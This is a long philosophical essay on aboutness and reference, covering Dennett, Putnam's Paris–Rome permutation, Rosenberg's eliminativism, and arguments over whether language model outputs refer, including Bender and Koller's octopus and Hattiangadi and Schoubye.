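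Dennett makes the idea more precise with printed patterns of dots. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form five black bars. A program then adds different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is only a little noise, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ..." takes fewer. When there is so much noise that listing the exceptions brings the total back up to 900 bits, the pattern has gone. He holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

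An atom-by-atom account of the Paris resident's walk to work would be like the full list of dots. "She wants to cross the river and believes that the bridge is on the left" is much shorter and lets us predict her route fairly well. The pattern is in her behavior and would be there even if nobody noticed it.

However, several different descriptions can pass this test, since each can be shorter than the full list and so pick out a real pattern. Two descriptions of a man's behavior may both pass even if only one says that he believes he has seen a horse. *Real Patterns* therefore gives more support to the claim that beliefs are real than to the claim that each person has one correct set of them. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) criticizes Dennett's account for being unclear about how much realism it involves, and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a physical system has a pattern to the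 extent that a short computer program could faithfully interpret the system as having it.

### From a coin to a horse

Dennett's argument that nothing further settles what people believe begins with the machine that went to Panama. In the United States, a quarter puts the machine's coin-testing mechanism into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight causes Q by the same physical laws. We naturally say that Q means "quarter" and that the machine makes a mistake when a slug causes Q. But according to Dennett and Haugeland, only the intentions of the people who build, own and use the machine make it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters or slugs.

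Once a Panamanian owner starts using the machine, a quarter-balboa is the right coin and a quarter is a slug. Suppose the machine has a counter that nobody reset after ten years of counting quarters. Dennett says the first quarter-balboa does not produce one last mistaken report of a quarter, as long as the owner chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas. Searle and Fodor would agree that there is nothing more to discover, since they think the machine's states have meaning only in a manner of speaking.

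When Jones sees a schmorse on his first day away from Earth, he is like the machine when it receives its first balboa. The animal puts him into the state that horses used to cause. His memories of horses are like the reading on the counter, and his saying "horse" does not settle which belief he has, because the people there call schmorses "horses" too. Dennett applies the same rules to Jones as to the machine, looking for the interpretation that makes the best sense of a thing in its setting. If two interpretations do equally well, there is no deeper fact about which belief Jones has.

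Dennett's opponents accept the verdict on the machine but don't extend it to Jones. In their view, the machine's state got its meaning only from people's purposes, so nothing else could settle that meaning when the purposes changed. Jones has no owner whose purposes gave his belief its content. To settle what his belief is about, Searle would appeal to Jones's conscious thought, and Burge and Kripke to his history and the people he learned his words from. On a causal view, for example, Jones got his concept from horses, so he is wrong on his first day among schmorses. After thirty years there, it may be hard to say which animal he has in mind, but that later borderline case doesn't show that there was no fact at the start.

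Dennett also gives a more difficult case. Imagine people who call the explosive gas in their marshes "glug". The only glug they have found is methane. One day they come across acetylene, another gas made of hydrogen and carbon, and call that "glug" too. Are they mistaken? Putnam's treatment of "water" suggests that they were naming a kind of stuff with a hidden nature. But methane is one such kind and gaseous hydrocarbons are a broader one. Nothing in the speakers' past favors either, so Dennett's conclusion is more plausible about glug than about horses.

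Dennett also supports the step from machine to person by comparing a written shopping list with a remembered one. Both guide the same purchases, and Dennett and Haugeland conclude that the marks on paper and whatever stores the list in the brain have exactly the same status. An opponent will ask who reads the remembered list, since a written list guides only someone who understands it. If the remembered list guides the shopper without anyone reading it, it differs from the written one in just the way the opponent thinks matters. Dennett's remaining argument is that natural selection designed people much as engineers designed the machine, which would make human aboutness derived as well.

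### Swapping Paris and Rome

Rabbit parts and marsh gas might be special cases. Putnam reworked Quine's thesis into an argument that affects every name in a language. It uses a permutation, a rule that pairs everything with exactly one thing so that nothing is left out or used twice. Let the permutation *p* swap Paris and Rome and pair everything else with itself. Then change the interpretation of the language in two ways:

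1. A name that referred to *x* now refers to *p*(*x*).
2. A predicate that applied to certain things now applies to what *p* pairs with those things.

The table shows what happens to a few words.

| Words | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Paris |
| "the Seine" | the Seine | the Seine |
| "lies on" | applies to Paris and the Seine, and to Rome and the Tiber | applies to Rome and the Seine, and to Paris and the Tiber |

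"Paris lies on the Seine" is true on the usual interpretation. On the new one, "Paris" refers to Rome, but "lies on" applies to Rome and the Seine, so the sentence is still true. "Rome lies on the Seine" is still false, because "Rome" now refers to Paris and "lies on" no longer applies to Paris and the Seine. If *R* is any relation on the usual interpretation and *R*′ is its replacement, then

*R*′(*p*(*a*), *p*(*b*)) if and only if *R*(*a*, *b*).

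So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The truth value of a sentence built with "and" or "not" depends only on the truth values of its parts, and "everything" still covers every object, since *p* leaves none out. All longer sentences therefore keep their truth values too, at least if we set aside opaque ones such as "Tom believes that ...".

The new "lies on" is an odd relation, the same as ordinary lying on something except that Paris and Rome trade places. But the oddity never shows up in conversation. A Parisian who points at the streets around her and says "This is Paris" still says something true, because "this" now also refers to Rome. Even the truth conditions stay the same if we make the same swap in every possible situation that contains both cities, so the sentence about the Seine is still true in exactly the situations where Paris lies on the Seine.

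Davidson accepted a result of this kind. In his example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He considered the result harmless because people can use either this scheme or the ordinary one, as long as they don't mix them. The result doesn't change which sentences are true, but it means that no set of true sentences, however large, is enough to connect a thought with Paris in particular.

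### Natural kinds, causes and conscious thoughts

Lewis answered that some meanings are better candidates than others because they are more natural. He used the example of Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things after it. Until that time, someone who says "green" behaves just as she would if she meant grue. Lewis held that she means green, because green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't. Similarly, the ordinary meaning of "lies on" is more natural than the one in which Paris and Rome trade places. Once "lies on" has its ordinary meaning, "Paris" can't refer to Rome without making "Paris lies on the Seine" false.

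The exceptions in the odd relation's definition don't explain what makes it odd, because people who had grown up with that relation would need exceptions to define ours. For this reason Lewis took naturalness to be a basic fact about the world, and those who doubt that nature favors some groupings over others won't accept his answer. His answer also fails in a universe with two exactly matching halves, each with its own Paris. A permutation that swaps the halves leaves every natural relation as it was, so naturalness can't explain why a speaker's "Paris" refers to the city in her own half.

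A causal connection could explain why the resident's name refers to Paris, since she uses it as she does because of Paris, not because of Rome or a matching city far away. Putnam anticipated this reply. Suppose we add the sentence "'Paris' refers to the city that causes people to use it" to our other beliefs. The permutation also changes what "causes" applies to, so the sentence comes out true even if "Paris" refers to Rome. The causal theory is "just more theory", and its words also need interpreting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Putnam's conclusion: "We interpret our languages, or nothing does."

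Realists, including Lewis, reply that Putnam has misunderstood the proposal. They require causes themselves to connect the name with the city, whatever anyone says about them, rather than requiring a sentence about causes to be true. A rope ties a boat to a dock whether or not anyone describes it. Putnam can still ask why this relation, and not some permuted version of it, should count as reference. But his retort shows only that *describing* a constraint won't fix what words refer to. The constraint itself might still do so, and the realists' reply seems right to that extent. They still need to explain which causal relation matters, and the frog's signal showed that there are many candidates.

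Other critics of Quine appeal to what people know about their own minds. The resident knows that she means Paris and not Rome without gathering evidence about her behavior. Searle, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock object that Quine's conclusion would rule out this knowledge. If translation between strangers is indeterminate, so is the meaning of her own words to herself, and then she doesn't determinately mean either city.

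Quine's defenders can point out that the sentence "I mean Paris, not Rome" also stays true under the permutation. Searle would answer that he is talking about the thought, not the sentence. This answer is somewhat convincing for the rabbit, since seeing a whole animal run past seems different from seeing a part or a stage of one, but it is less convincing for cities. Even Horgan and Tienson, who think experience gives thoughts much of their content, allow that two people with identical experiences can be thinking of different individuals. If so, consciousness can't rule out the permutation without help from something outside the thinker.

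### Who interprets the interpreter?

If the resident has beliefs only because someone could interpret her as having them, the interpreter must understand what she does and reach conclusions about it. The interpreter then has beliefs too, and seems to need another interpreter, and so on without end. Kriegel can stop this regress because the ideal interpreter in his account has conscious experiences whose aboutness doesn't come from anyone else, but an interpretationist who says that all aboutness depends on interpretation can't stop it.

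The usual reply to the regress objection is that the interpreter doesn't have to exist. Lewis imagines a "mighty knower" who works out a person's beliefs from the physical facts, but he says the knower only dramatizes the question of what those facts determine and can be dropped. Dennett likewise counts a pattern as real if a short description exists, even if nobody has thought of it. If no one needs to do any interpreting, the regress doesn't start.

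This reply makes the view less radical than its name suggests. Karl's beliefs do not get their aboutness from an interpreter, who may never exist, so by the definition used here they could have original intentionality, even if there is sometimes no fact about exactly what they are. But Dennett often describes the intentional stance as something we are free to adopt or not, and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* notes that such remarks have drawn criticism, some of it intemperate. The remarks are harmless if he means only that we can choose whether to look for the pattern, but the regress returns if our choice is what gives Jones his beliefs.

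A smaller circularity may remain, because under Lewis's principle of charity, we credit Karl with what *we* would have believed in his place, so our own beliefs seem to be part of the standard for his. Lewis replies by asking whether we would do better to go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair answer about how to apply the principle, since everyone has to use their own judgment of what is reasonable. But if Karl's beliefs depend on what is in fact reasonable, and not on who is judging, then the principle should not need to mention "we", just as the account did not need the mighty knower.

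### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show that sensible behavior is not enough for having a mind. People can type only so many different things in an hour. Block imagined programmers going through all the possibilities, choosing a sensible reply to each in light of everything typed before it, and storing the results in an enormous table. When someone asks the machine which river runs through Paris, it just finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, yet judging only by its replies, it is as easy to interpret as a person who knows Paris.

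Nobody could build Block's table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible 100-word conversations. Even if only one in 10<sup>300</sup> made sense, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe has only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But Block was interested in what is possible in principle, and a theory of what belief *is* should also be correct about things that will never exist. An interpretationist could claim only to describe actual believers, as Papineau did in response to Swampman, but would then, like Papineau, be giving up the attempt to explain what belief is.

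The programmers probably did all the thinking, and talking to the machine is like corresponding with people who wrote their letters in advance. If so, the machine's sentences have derived meaning, as a guidebook's do. But this description relies on where the replies came from, and someone who thinks that beliefs are patterns in behavior can't appeal to that without adding to the theory. By the standard of *Real Patterns*, the machine's replies do contain a pattern, because the description "it answers as a well-informed Parisian would" is far shorter than the table.

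Lewis is in a better position, because the physical facts he uses include what happens inside the system. In the 1983 postscripts he says that a scheme of interpretation should probably identify particular attitudes with particular physical states, just as a calculator's register 17 holds its number whatever sum the calculator is doing. Block's machine has no such state for the belief that Paris lies on the Seine, because the entries that supply the answer in different conversations are unrelated. Lewis could therefore deny that the machine believes anything about Paris. But he would then have to say the same of a woman who had lived sensibly in Paris all her life, if surgeons discovered that her brain worked by looking everything up.

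## The view that nothing is about anything

A woman whose brain looked everything up might have no beliefs about Paris. Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks no one has any, however their brain works. His view is a form of eliminative materialism, which denies that certain kinds of mental state exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the term to a 1968 article by James Cornman. Paul and Patricia Churchland made the position famous in the 1980s by arguing that beliefs and desires belong to a poor theory of behavior, as epicycles belonged to a poor theory of the planets.

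### The Paris neurons

Rosenberg starts from the claim that the physical facts fix all the facts. If a memory is about Paris, something physical must make it so. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011) he argues that nothing physical could. Secular Frontier's *I Seem to be Thinking about Alex Rosenberg* lays out the argument before criticizing it, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If a woman remembers Paris, her memory is a state of some of her neurons, and these Paris neurons are a clump of matter.
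2. Paris is another clump of matter.
3. Physics describes many relations between clumps of matter, but aboutness is not one of them.
4. A stop sign is also a clump of matter, and it is about stopping only because people interpret it that way.
5. So the Paris neurons could be about Paris only if something in the brain interpreted them as being about Paris.
6. The interpreter could only be more neurons, and these would have to be about the Paris neurons.
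7. They would then need an interpreter too, and so on without end.
8. So the Paris neurons are not about Paris. Since nothing in the argument depends on the choice of city, no brain state is about anything.

Rosenberg extends the conclusion to language in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality*, his 2009 summary of the book for the National Humanities Center. He thinks that words, if they have meaning at all, get it from speakers' beliefs and desires, roughly as Grice said. So if there are no beliefs or desires, a guidebook isn't about Paris either.

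### Does a sign need a reader?

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. A stop sign has derived aboutness, so it needs people to interpret it, but the causal and functional theories say brain states get their aboutness in another way. When one beaver slaps its tail, the others dive in response to the splash without having any thoughts about it. If a signal can have content because of how others use it, even if they don't understand it, the regress never starts.

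Step 3 also proves less than it seems to. Grandmothers don't appear in any law of physics, but a chain of physical events can make a woman a grandmother without anyone interpreting her as one. Aboutness could be the same sort of relation.

In the podcast interview *Alex Rosenberg on Naturalism, History, and Theory of Mind*, the physicist Carroll proposed that when we say a stop sign is about stopping, we mean that cars tend to stop where there is a sign and not where there isn't. Rosenberg replied that this describes the symptoms of meaning without explaining how a brain could have any. For him, the deep question is how one piece of matter could be about another purely because of how it is organized. Carroll said he had never claimed that organization alone was enough, and externalists could say the same. But Carroll's relation is too simple, because drivers also slow down where there are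 potholes, and potholes aren't about slowing down. So Rosenberg can fairly ask which relation makes one thing about another.

Rosenberg doubts that any relation is selective enough to settle what a state is about. Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "moving speck", and he took this to be a problem for Darwin's theory. In a passage that Feser (2013) quotes, Rosenberg replies that Darwin's theory is safe and that the argument works against content in the brain. On this reasoning, the frog's signal has neither meaning. The permutation that swaps Paris and Rome raises a similar doubt about names. Rosenberg told Carroll that functional theories were the only serious attempt to fit aboutness into a physical world, and that they had failed.

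However, a signal without an exact meaning may still have some meaning. The frog's signal, for example, clearly doesn't mean "heron". Rosenberg can reply that beliefs have to be more exact than that. We explain why the resident turns left by matching her desire to reach the river with a belief about where the river is, and the match depends on the content of each. The demand is reasonable, but people's brain states might meet it, since they have many more connections with the world, and with each other, than a frog's do. The failure of the theories so far is only weak evidence that every such theory will fail.

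Someone convinced that physics leaves no room for aboutness can give up either aboutness or the claim that only science tells us what is real. Feser agrees with Rosenberg that the two are incompatible, but he thinks it is incoherent to say that nothing is about anything, so he rejects the claim about science.

Other critics accuse Rosenberg of assuming that the whole brain must lack whatever its parts lack. Michael McKenna, commenting on the National Humanities Center summary, points out that a car can go fast although none of its parts can. In an example from Secular Frontier, 10,000 people in a stadium each hold up a card of a single color, and together the cards form a portrait of Barack Obama. These examples would be a good answer if Rosenberg had said only that single neurons aren't about anything, but he also says that neuroscientists have found no aboutness at any higher level of organization.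 The portrait is also a poor example because Rosenberg can reply that, like the stop sign, it represents something only to people who interpret it that way.

### What the rat doesn't read

Arguments like these failed to convince other philosophers, so Rosenberg now relies mostly on neuroscience. His *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022) begins with a patient known as H.M., who lost the ability to form many kinds of new memory when surgeons destroyed his hippocampus. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser later recorded from single neurons in and around the hippocampus in rats, work for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 2014.

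Some of these neurons, called grid cells, fire in patterns that depend on the space the rat is in and how it is moving. They send signals to place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in particular places. Experimenters who know which cells are firing can tell where the rat is and which way it is heading. Rosenberg says they can also use the patterns that pass between the hippocampus and other areas to predict which of two paths the rat will take.

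Only the experimenter uses the firings as a map. "Experimenters decode firing patterns. Rats don't," Rosenberg writes in Duke Science & Society's *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?*. In the rat, the firings just drive behavior. Firings are the same kind of electrical event all over the brain, and one records a location and another a smell only because of where each comes in the chain of causes leading to behavior. Rosenberg concludes that the rat's brain does everything a belief about the rat's location would do, yet contains nothing that is about that location. Human brains have the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, so he thinks they work the same way.

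Rosenberg is right that the rat doesn't read its own place cells. This is an objection to theories that posit a reader inside the head, but Dretske and Millikan posit none. Their theories rely instead on the fact that the cells' firing depends on where the rat is, and that the rat finds its way because of this dependence. If the rat were at one end of the cage and its cells fired as they normally do at the other, it would presumably set off in the wrong direction, and a functional theorist would say that its brain had misrepresented where it was. Rosenberg offers the firings' place in the chain of causes as an alternative to content, but these theorists think that content consists largely in having such a place.

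Neuroscientists constantly speak of representations, and Rosenberg accepts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of this usage. Roughly, a part of the brain represents something if it correlates with that thing or matches its structure, and the brain relies on this to achieve results that natural selection, learning or survival has stabilized. Shea sets aside the features that distinguish a person's beliefs, such as consciousness and a role in giving reasons to others. Rosenberg treats this as a tacit admission that what neuroscientists call representation isn't aboutness. But Shea can deny that a place cell has beliefs and still hold that its firing has content. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call what place cells do "aboutness".

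The inference from rats to people is also weak. A rat's record of where it is in a cage is a poor model for the belief that Paris is the capital of France. A person can hold that belief anywhere, put it into words and give it up if corrected. The record and the belief might rely on similar cells and still differ in how the brain organizes and uses those cells.

### Silent speech

Rosenberg rejects the common objection that people can simply tell they are thinking about Paris. He grants that they are conscious and that their thoughts seem to them to be about things, but he denies that this is evidence that the thoughts *are* about things. In his Duke Science & Society essay, he says that once people could speak, silent speech began to run through their minds, and they mistook its sounds for thoughts with meanings.

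Rosenberg invites readers to test this with an example from Horgan and Tienson, "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". At first it sounds like noise. Once readers learn that "dog" is also a verb meaning to follow, they hear that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the experience now includes a meaning, but Rosenberg thinks it includes only new mental images. This is the old dispute about whether thinking has a feel of its own, and his test doesn't settle it.

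The illusion is also hard to describe without aboutness. If it falsely seems to a woman that she is thinking about Paris, something in her mind is about Paris, or at least about her own thinking. Secular Frontier asks how anyone could think that she is thinking of something if she can't think of it. Rosenberg answers in a footnote that "illusion" should refer to behavior that fails to match the surroundings. This avoids the contradiction but gives up the usual meaning of "illusion", in which things seem to someone different from how they are.

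### What Dennett keeps

Dennett and Rosenberg both deny that people have original intentionality. But Dennett counts beliefs as real patterns in behavior, so on his view it is true that the resident believes the bridge is on the left. Rosenberg agrees that it is useful to say so. He thinks that explaining people by their beliefs and desires, which psychologists call the theory of mind, helped our ancestors cooperate and survive. But he points out that the theory's predictions have hardly improved in thousands of years, and he refuses to accept a theory as true merely because it is useful.

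Carroll, whose position is close to Dennett's, holds that talk of beliefs, like talk of chairs, is true at one level of description, although neither beliefs nor chairs appear in fundamental physics. Rosenberg replied that claims are simply true or false, not "true at a level of description". This doesn't refute Dennett, because the pattern in the resident's behavior is a physical fact, and if having a belief consists in fitting such a pattern, then it is true without qualification that she has one. Rosenberg needs the further premise that a belief must be a state inside her that causes her behavior because of its content.

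Rosenberg's view goes much further than denying that the brain stores sentences. The National Humanities Center summary moves quickly from the claim that the brain doesn't store information in sentences to the claim that there are no beliefs. The historian Richard Carrier objected in a comment that sentences are only a way of communicating beliefs, and he is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. A street map of Paris contains no sentences apart from its labels, but it can still put the Louvre on the wrong side of the river. Someone who thinks the brain works more like a map than a book can accept everything Rosenberg says about sentences and still hold that thoughts are about things. The Paris neurons argument, if it worked, would rule out maps in the head too.

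### The charge of self-refutation

Rosenberg's *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* seems to be about reality, which conflicts with his view that nothing is about anything. In *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science* (2020), van Woudenberg makes the same objection to Rosenberg's later book, *How History Gets Things Wrong*, which argues that nobody can explain Hitler's actions by his beliefs because he had none. The book appears to express a belief that there are no beliefs and a desire that readers stop believing in desires. Van Woudenberg considers the reply that Rosenberg thinks as scientists do and only talks like everyone else, but rejects it because thinking as scientists do is still thinking about something.

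Rosenberg told Carroll that the charge was a "cheap shot" but also a serious issue. It is a cheap shot if it just assumes that nobody could write a book without having beliefs, since Rosenberg denies this. Paul Churchland compared the charge to arguing that people who deny that a vital spirit keeps us alive must be wrong, because without one they would be dead.

Paul Boghossian's version, which Rosenberg discusses at length, doesn't depend on what writers think. To have content is to have truth conditions, and any good argument that thoughts lack content applies equally to sentences. If nothing has content, the sentence "nothing has content" has no truth conditions and can't be true.

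Rosenberg accepts that he must explain how language works without content, and he looks to evolution for an explanation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has used mathematical models to show that natural selection can produce signaling systems among creatures as simple as microbes. Rosenberg hopes to explain human speech as a very elaborate way of coordinating behavior. On truth, he points to deflationary theories, on which calling a sentence true just repeats the sentence without attributing a special property to it. Boghossian replies that an eliminativist can't rely on such a theory, because denying that a meaningful statement has truth conditions requires a notion of truth on which having them takes more than being a meaningful statement. Rosenberg answers that every attempt to say what truth is has failed because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", so no theory of truth is secure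 enough to refute him.

He admits that this isn't enough, because he still wants to say that neuroscience is better than the theory of mind. So he proposes that some real but still unknown property distinguishes theories that predict well from theories that don't. He calls this property "eurt", which is "true" backwards, and its opposite "eslaf".

This is ingenious, but predicting well already seems to involve aboutness. A theory predicts that a rat will turn left only if some part of the theory is about the rat, and the prediction succeeds only if the rat turns left. Feser (2009), in *rosenberg responds to his critics*, makes a similar objection to Rosenberg's claim that eliminativists' writings convey information and misinformation. Rosenberg means information in the statistical sense of a change in probabilities. But in Dretske's strict version of that sense, information is never false,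 so it is hard to see what misinformation would be. The self-refutation charge shows that Rosenberg can't yet explain, in terms he accepts, what would make his view better than its rivals, though it doesn't prove that anything is about anything.

### The resident and Watson

In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. People comforted themselves that it didn't know what its answers meant. In Duke Science & Society, Rosenberg agrees, but says that human brains work the same way and that thoughts with meanings play no more part in a brain than in a machine. He concludes that neuroscience is a greater threat to human distinctiveness than AI is. If he is right, a language model's sentences aren't about Paris, and neither are the resident's thoughts, the one-sentence reader's belief or the guidebook. The model's lack of aboutness then wouldn't show that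 it lacks something people have.

Rosenberg reasons that computers don't think about anything, that brains are computers, and that brains therefore don't think about anything. Secular Frontier points out that Rosenberg gives no argument in the book that a computer could never think about things. A reader may be more certain that she can think about Paris than that no computer can. She could then accept that her brain is a computer and conclude that at least one computer thinks about Paris.

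## Whether the words a language model writes refer to anything

If Rosenberg is right, the word "Paris" refers to nothing, whoever writes it. Most philosophers think that a Parisian who writes "Paris is crowded today" does refer to a city, and they then have to decide what to say about a language model that produces the same sentence. Three claims about the model's sentence are easy to confuse:

1. The word "Paris" refers to the city.
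2. The model refers to the city by producing the word.
3. Readers treat the word as referring to the city.

A photocopier doesn't refer to anything, but when it copies a page of a guidebook, the word "Paris" on the copy still refers to Paris. So words can refer to something even when the machine that produced them doesn't. If the wind blew sand into the shape of the word, a passer-by might read it as the city's name, but neither the wind nor the shape would refer to Paris. Nobody disputes that readers can interpret a language model's words as referring to things. Most of the argument is about whether the words actually do.

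### An octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They used "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file, and "meaning" for a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*).

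Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything the islanders write about, but it becomes good at predicting how each will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when she describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can send back something encouraging. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

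As a prediction about what text-trained systems would be able to write, this has aged badly. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, having trained on vastly more text than two castaways could exchange. But useful advice doesn't prove that the adviser's words refer. The argument against reference runs roughly as follows:

1. A text-only model receives nothing but strings of symbols.
2. The way symbols are arranged doesn't settle what they refer to.
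3. So nothing the model receives settles what its words refer to.
4. So its words don't refer.

The second step is hard to deny. A permutation that swaps Paris and Rome leaves every sentence in the training text as true as before. Grindrod adds that a model could train on an invented language whose words referred to nothing, and would presumably still learn to predict the next word well. The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps, because something the model has no access to might determine what its words refer to.

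### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen make this reply with two cases. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who knows of Peano only from one false sentence, texts the same words to someone. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything.

Luke's knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because the one substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Nor does Luke need to be right that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, borrowing a move from Kripke, imagine that both men were known in their lifetimes as "Georg Kreisel" and got their present names later. Luke would still refer to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

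A model that trains on Luke's sentence gets the name from the same source. The symbols in its input have a history, which can connect the name with Peano even if the model has no access to that history. Similarly, the octopus has never seen a coconut, but it got the word from people who had.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that isolation from the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring, and that reference depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. They don't claim to have shown that models' words do refer. Models hold ordinary conversations, which is some evidence that they belong to such a community. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but models are good at learning such connections between words.

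Membership in a linguistic community might also require intentions. Requiring Luke to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs would be too strong, because he would then be talking about Gödel. A weaker requirement is that he implicitly intends to use the name as his community does. Children can meet this requirement without being able to say anything about reference or communities, but ants can't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can, and they also set aside the claim that the model itself refers.

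They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages decoded from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!", and one day he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Most people would probably accept that he is talking about Peano. This is a good reason to think that reference doesn't require sensory contact with the world. It is less helpful in deciding whether reference requires intentions, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he wants to get out and means to say so.

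### Which bat is in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take up the question that Mandelkern and Linzen left open. They agree that a speaker can refer to things she knows almost nothing about. Their argument has two premises:

1. A model's words have literal meanings only if the model has suitable intentions, along with beliefs about what the words mean.
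2. Models have no such intentions or beliefs.

It follows that their outputs have no literal meaning, and so don't refer.

The case for the first premise starts from ambiguity. A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks the object is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners assume she means the equipment, and on that interpretation her sentence is true. Yet most people would say that she has said something false. Her intention seems to have determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the other interpretation was more natural to her listeners.

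Other words raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. A boy who is 130 centimeters tall is "quite tall" for a five-year-old but not for a human being. Even words that seem unambiguous can mean different things in different communities, because their meanings depend on convention. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention helps determine which variety she is speaking. A general intention to speak as one's community does would not be enough to settle what a word refers to, because a community can use the same word, such as "bat", for more than one thing.

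Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require anyone to think about conventions while speaking. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her implicit intention consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept explains what she says.

They give several reasons for the second premise. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and the token for "bat" gets the same number whichever bat the writer had in mind. The same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for words. Training only rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has beliefs at all, they are about tokens. Finally, the model picks each token partly at random and may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

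The point about "bat" holds only at the first stage of processing. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes how a modern network then adjusts the numbers for each word to fit the surrounding words, so that "play" in "the children play" gets different numbers from "play" in "theatrical play". A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of such numbers could be interpreted in endlessly many ways, but the same is true of the firings of Sita's neurons, and they don't conclude that she has no concepts.

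The point about proteins shows that the network's design doesn't make it a user of language, but leaves open whether training could. The argument from training rewards is also inconclusive, since natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, yet people have beliefs about much else. Inconsistent answers are a better reason to doubt that a model believes what it writes, but a sentence can refer to Paris without expressing anyone's belief. These replies don't prove that models have intentions, but they suggest that assessing the second premise requires looking more carefully at what happens inside a model.

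### What the aardvark shows

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the suggestion that a model could inherit the reference of names in its training text. They argue from Kripke's example of someone naming an aardvark "Napoleon" that a name keeps its reference only if the new user intends to defer to earlier users.

Kripke did require such an intention, but his example supports a weaker claim. The aardvark's owner intends to use the name for his pet, and this competing intention unsurprisingly breaks the link with the emperor. The example doesn't show that the link also breaks when there is no intention either way.

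Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original does, although the photocopier intends nothing. Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning, and the copier preserves that meaning because it hardly alters the text. This suggests that whatever produced the latest copy of a text needn't have intentions, though they may be needed somewhere in the text's history. The question is then whether a language model preserves meaning as a photocopier does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Jessica Pepp, who defends reference without intentions, is among those who compare language models to copying devices.

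People learn a lot from language models, which needs explaining if the models don't preserve meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the output an "ersatz" meaning by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers, "A bat is a mammal and can fly." On their view, no fact settles whether "bat" here means the animal. The user assumes it does because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false.

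This is hard to believe, because the rest of the sentence seems to settle the matter. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what comes later in a conversation can help determine what an earlier word referred to. Sita's mistake about the window shows that the most natural interpretation isn't always right, but in her case an intention overrode it. If a model has no intentions, nothing overrides the natural interpretation, so it may be correct.

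### Accounts that do without intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that existing theories of reference are modeled too closely on human beings. Cappelen and Dever keep the idea that reference depends on causes outside the speaker but drop the requirement of any mental state. They propose that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a body of information the system received in training. This adapts Evans's explanation of how "Madagascar" came to refer to an island. Most of what a model has received in connection with "Paris" comes, through many writers, from the French capital, so the name denotes that city.

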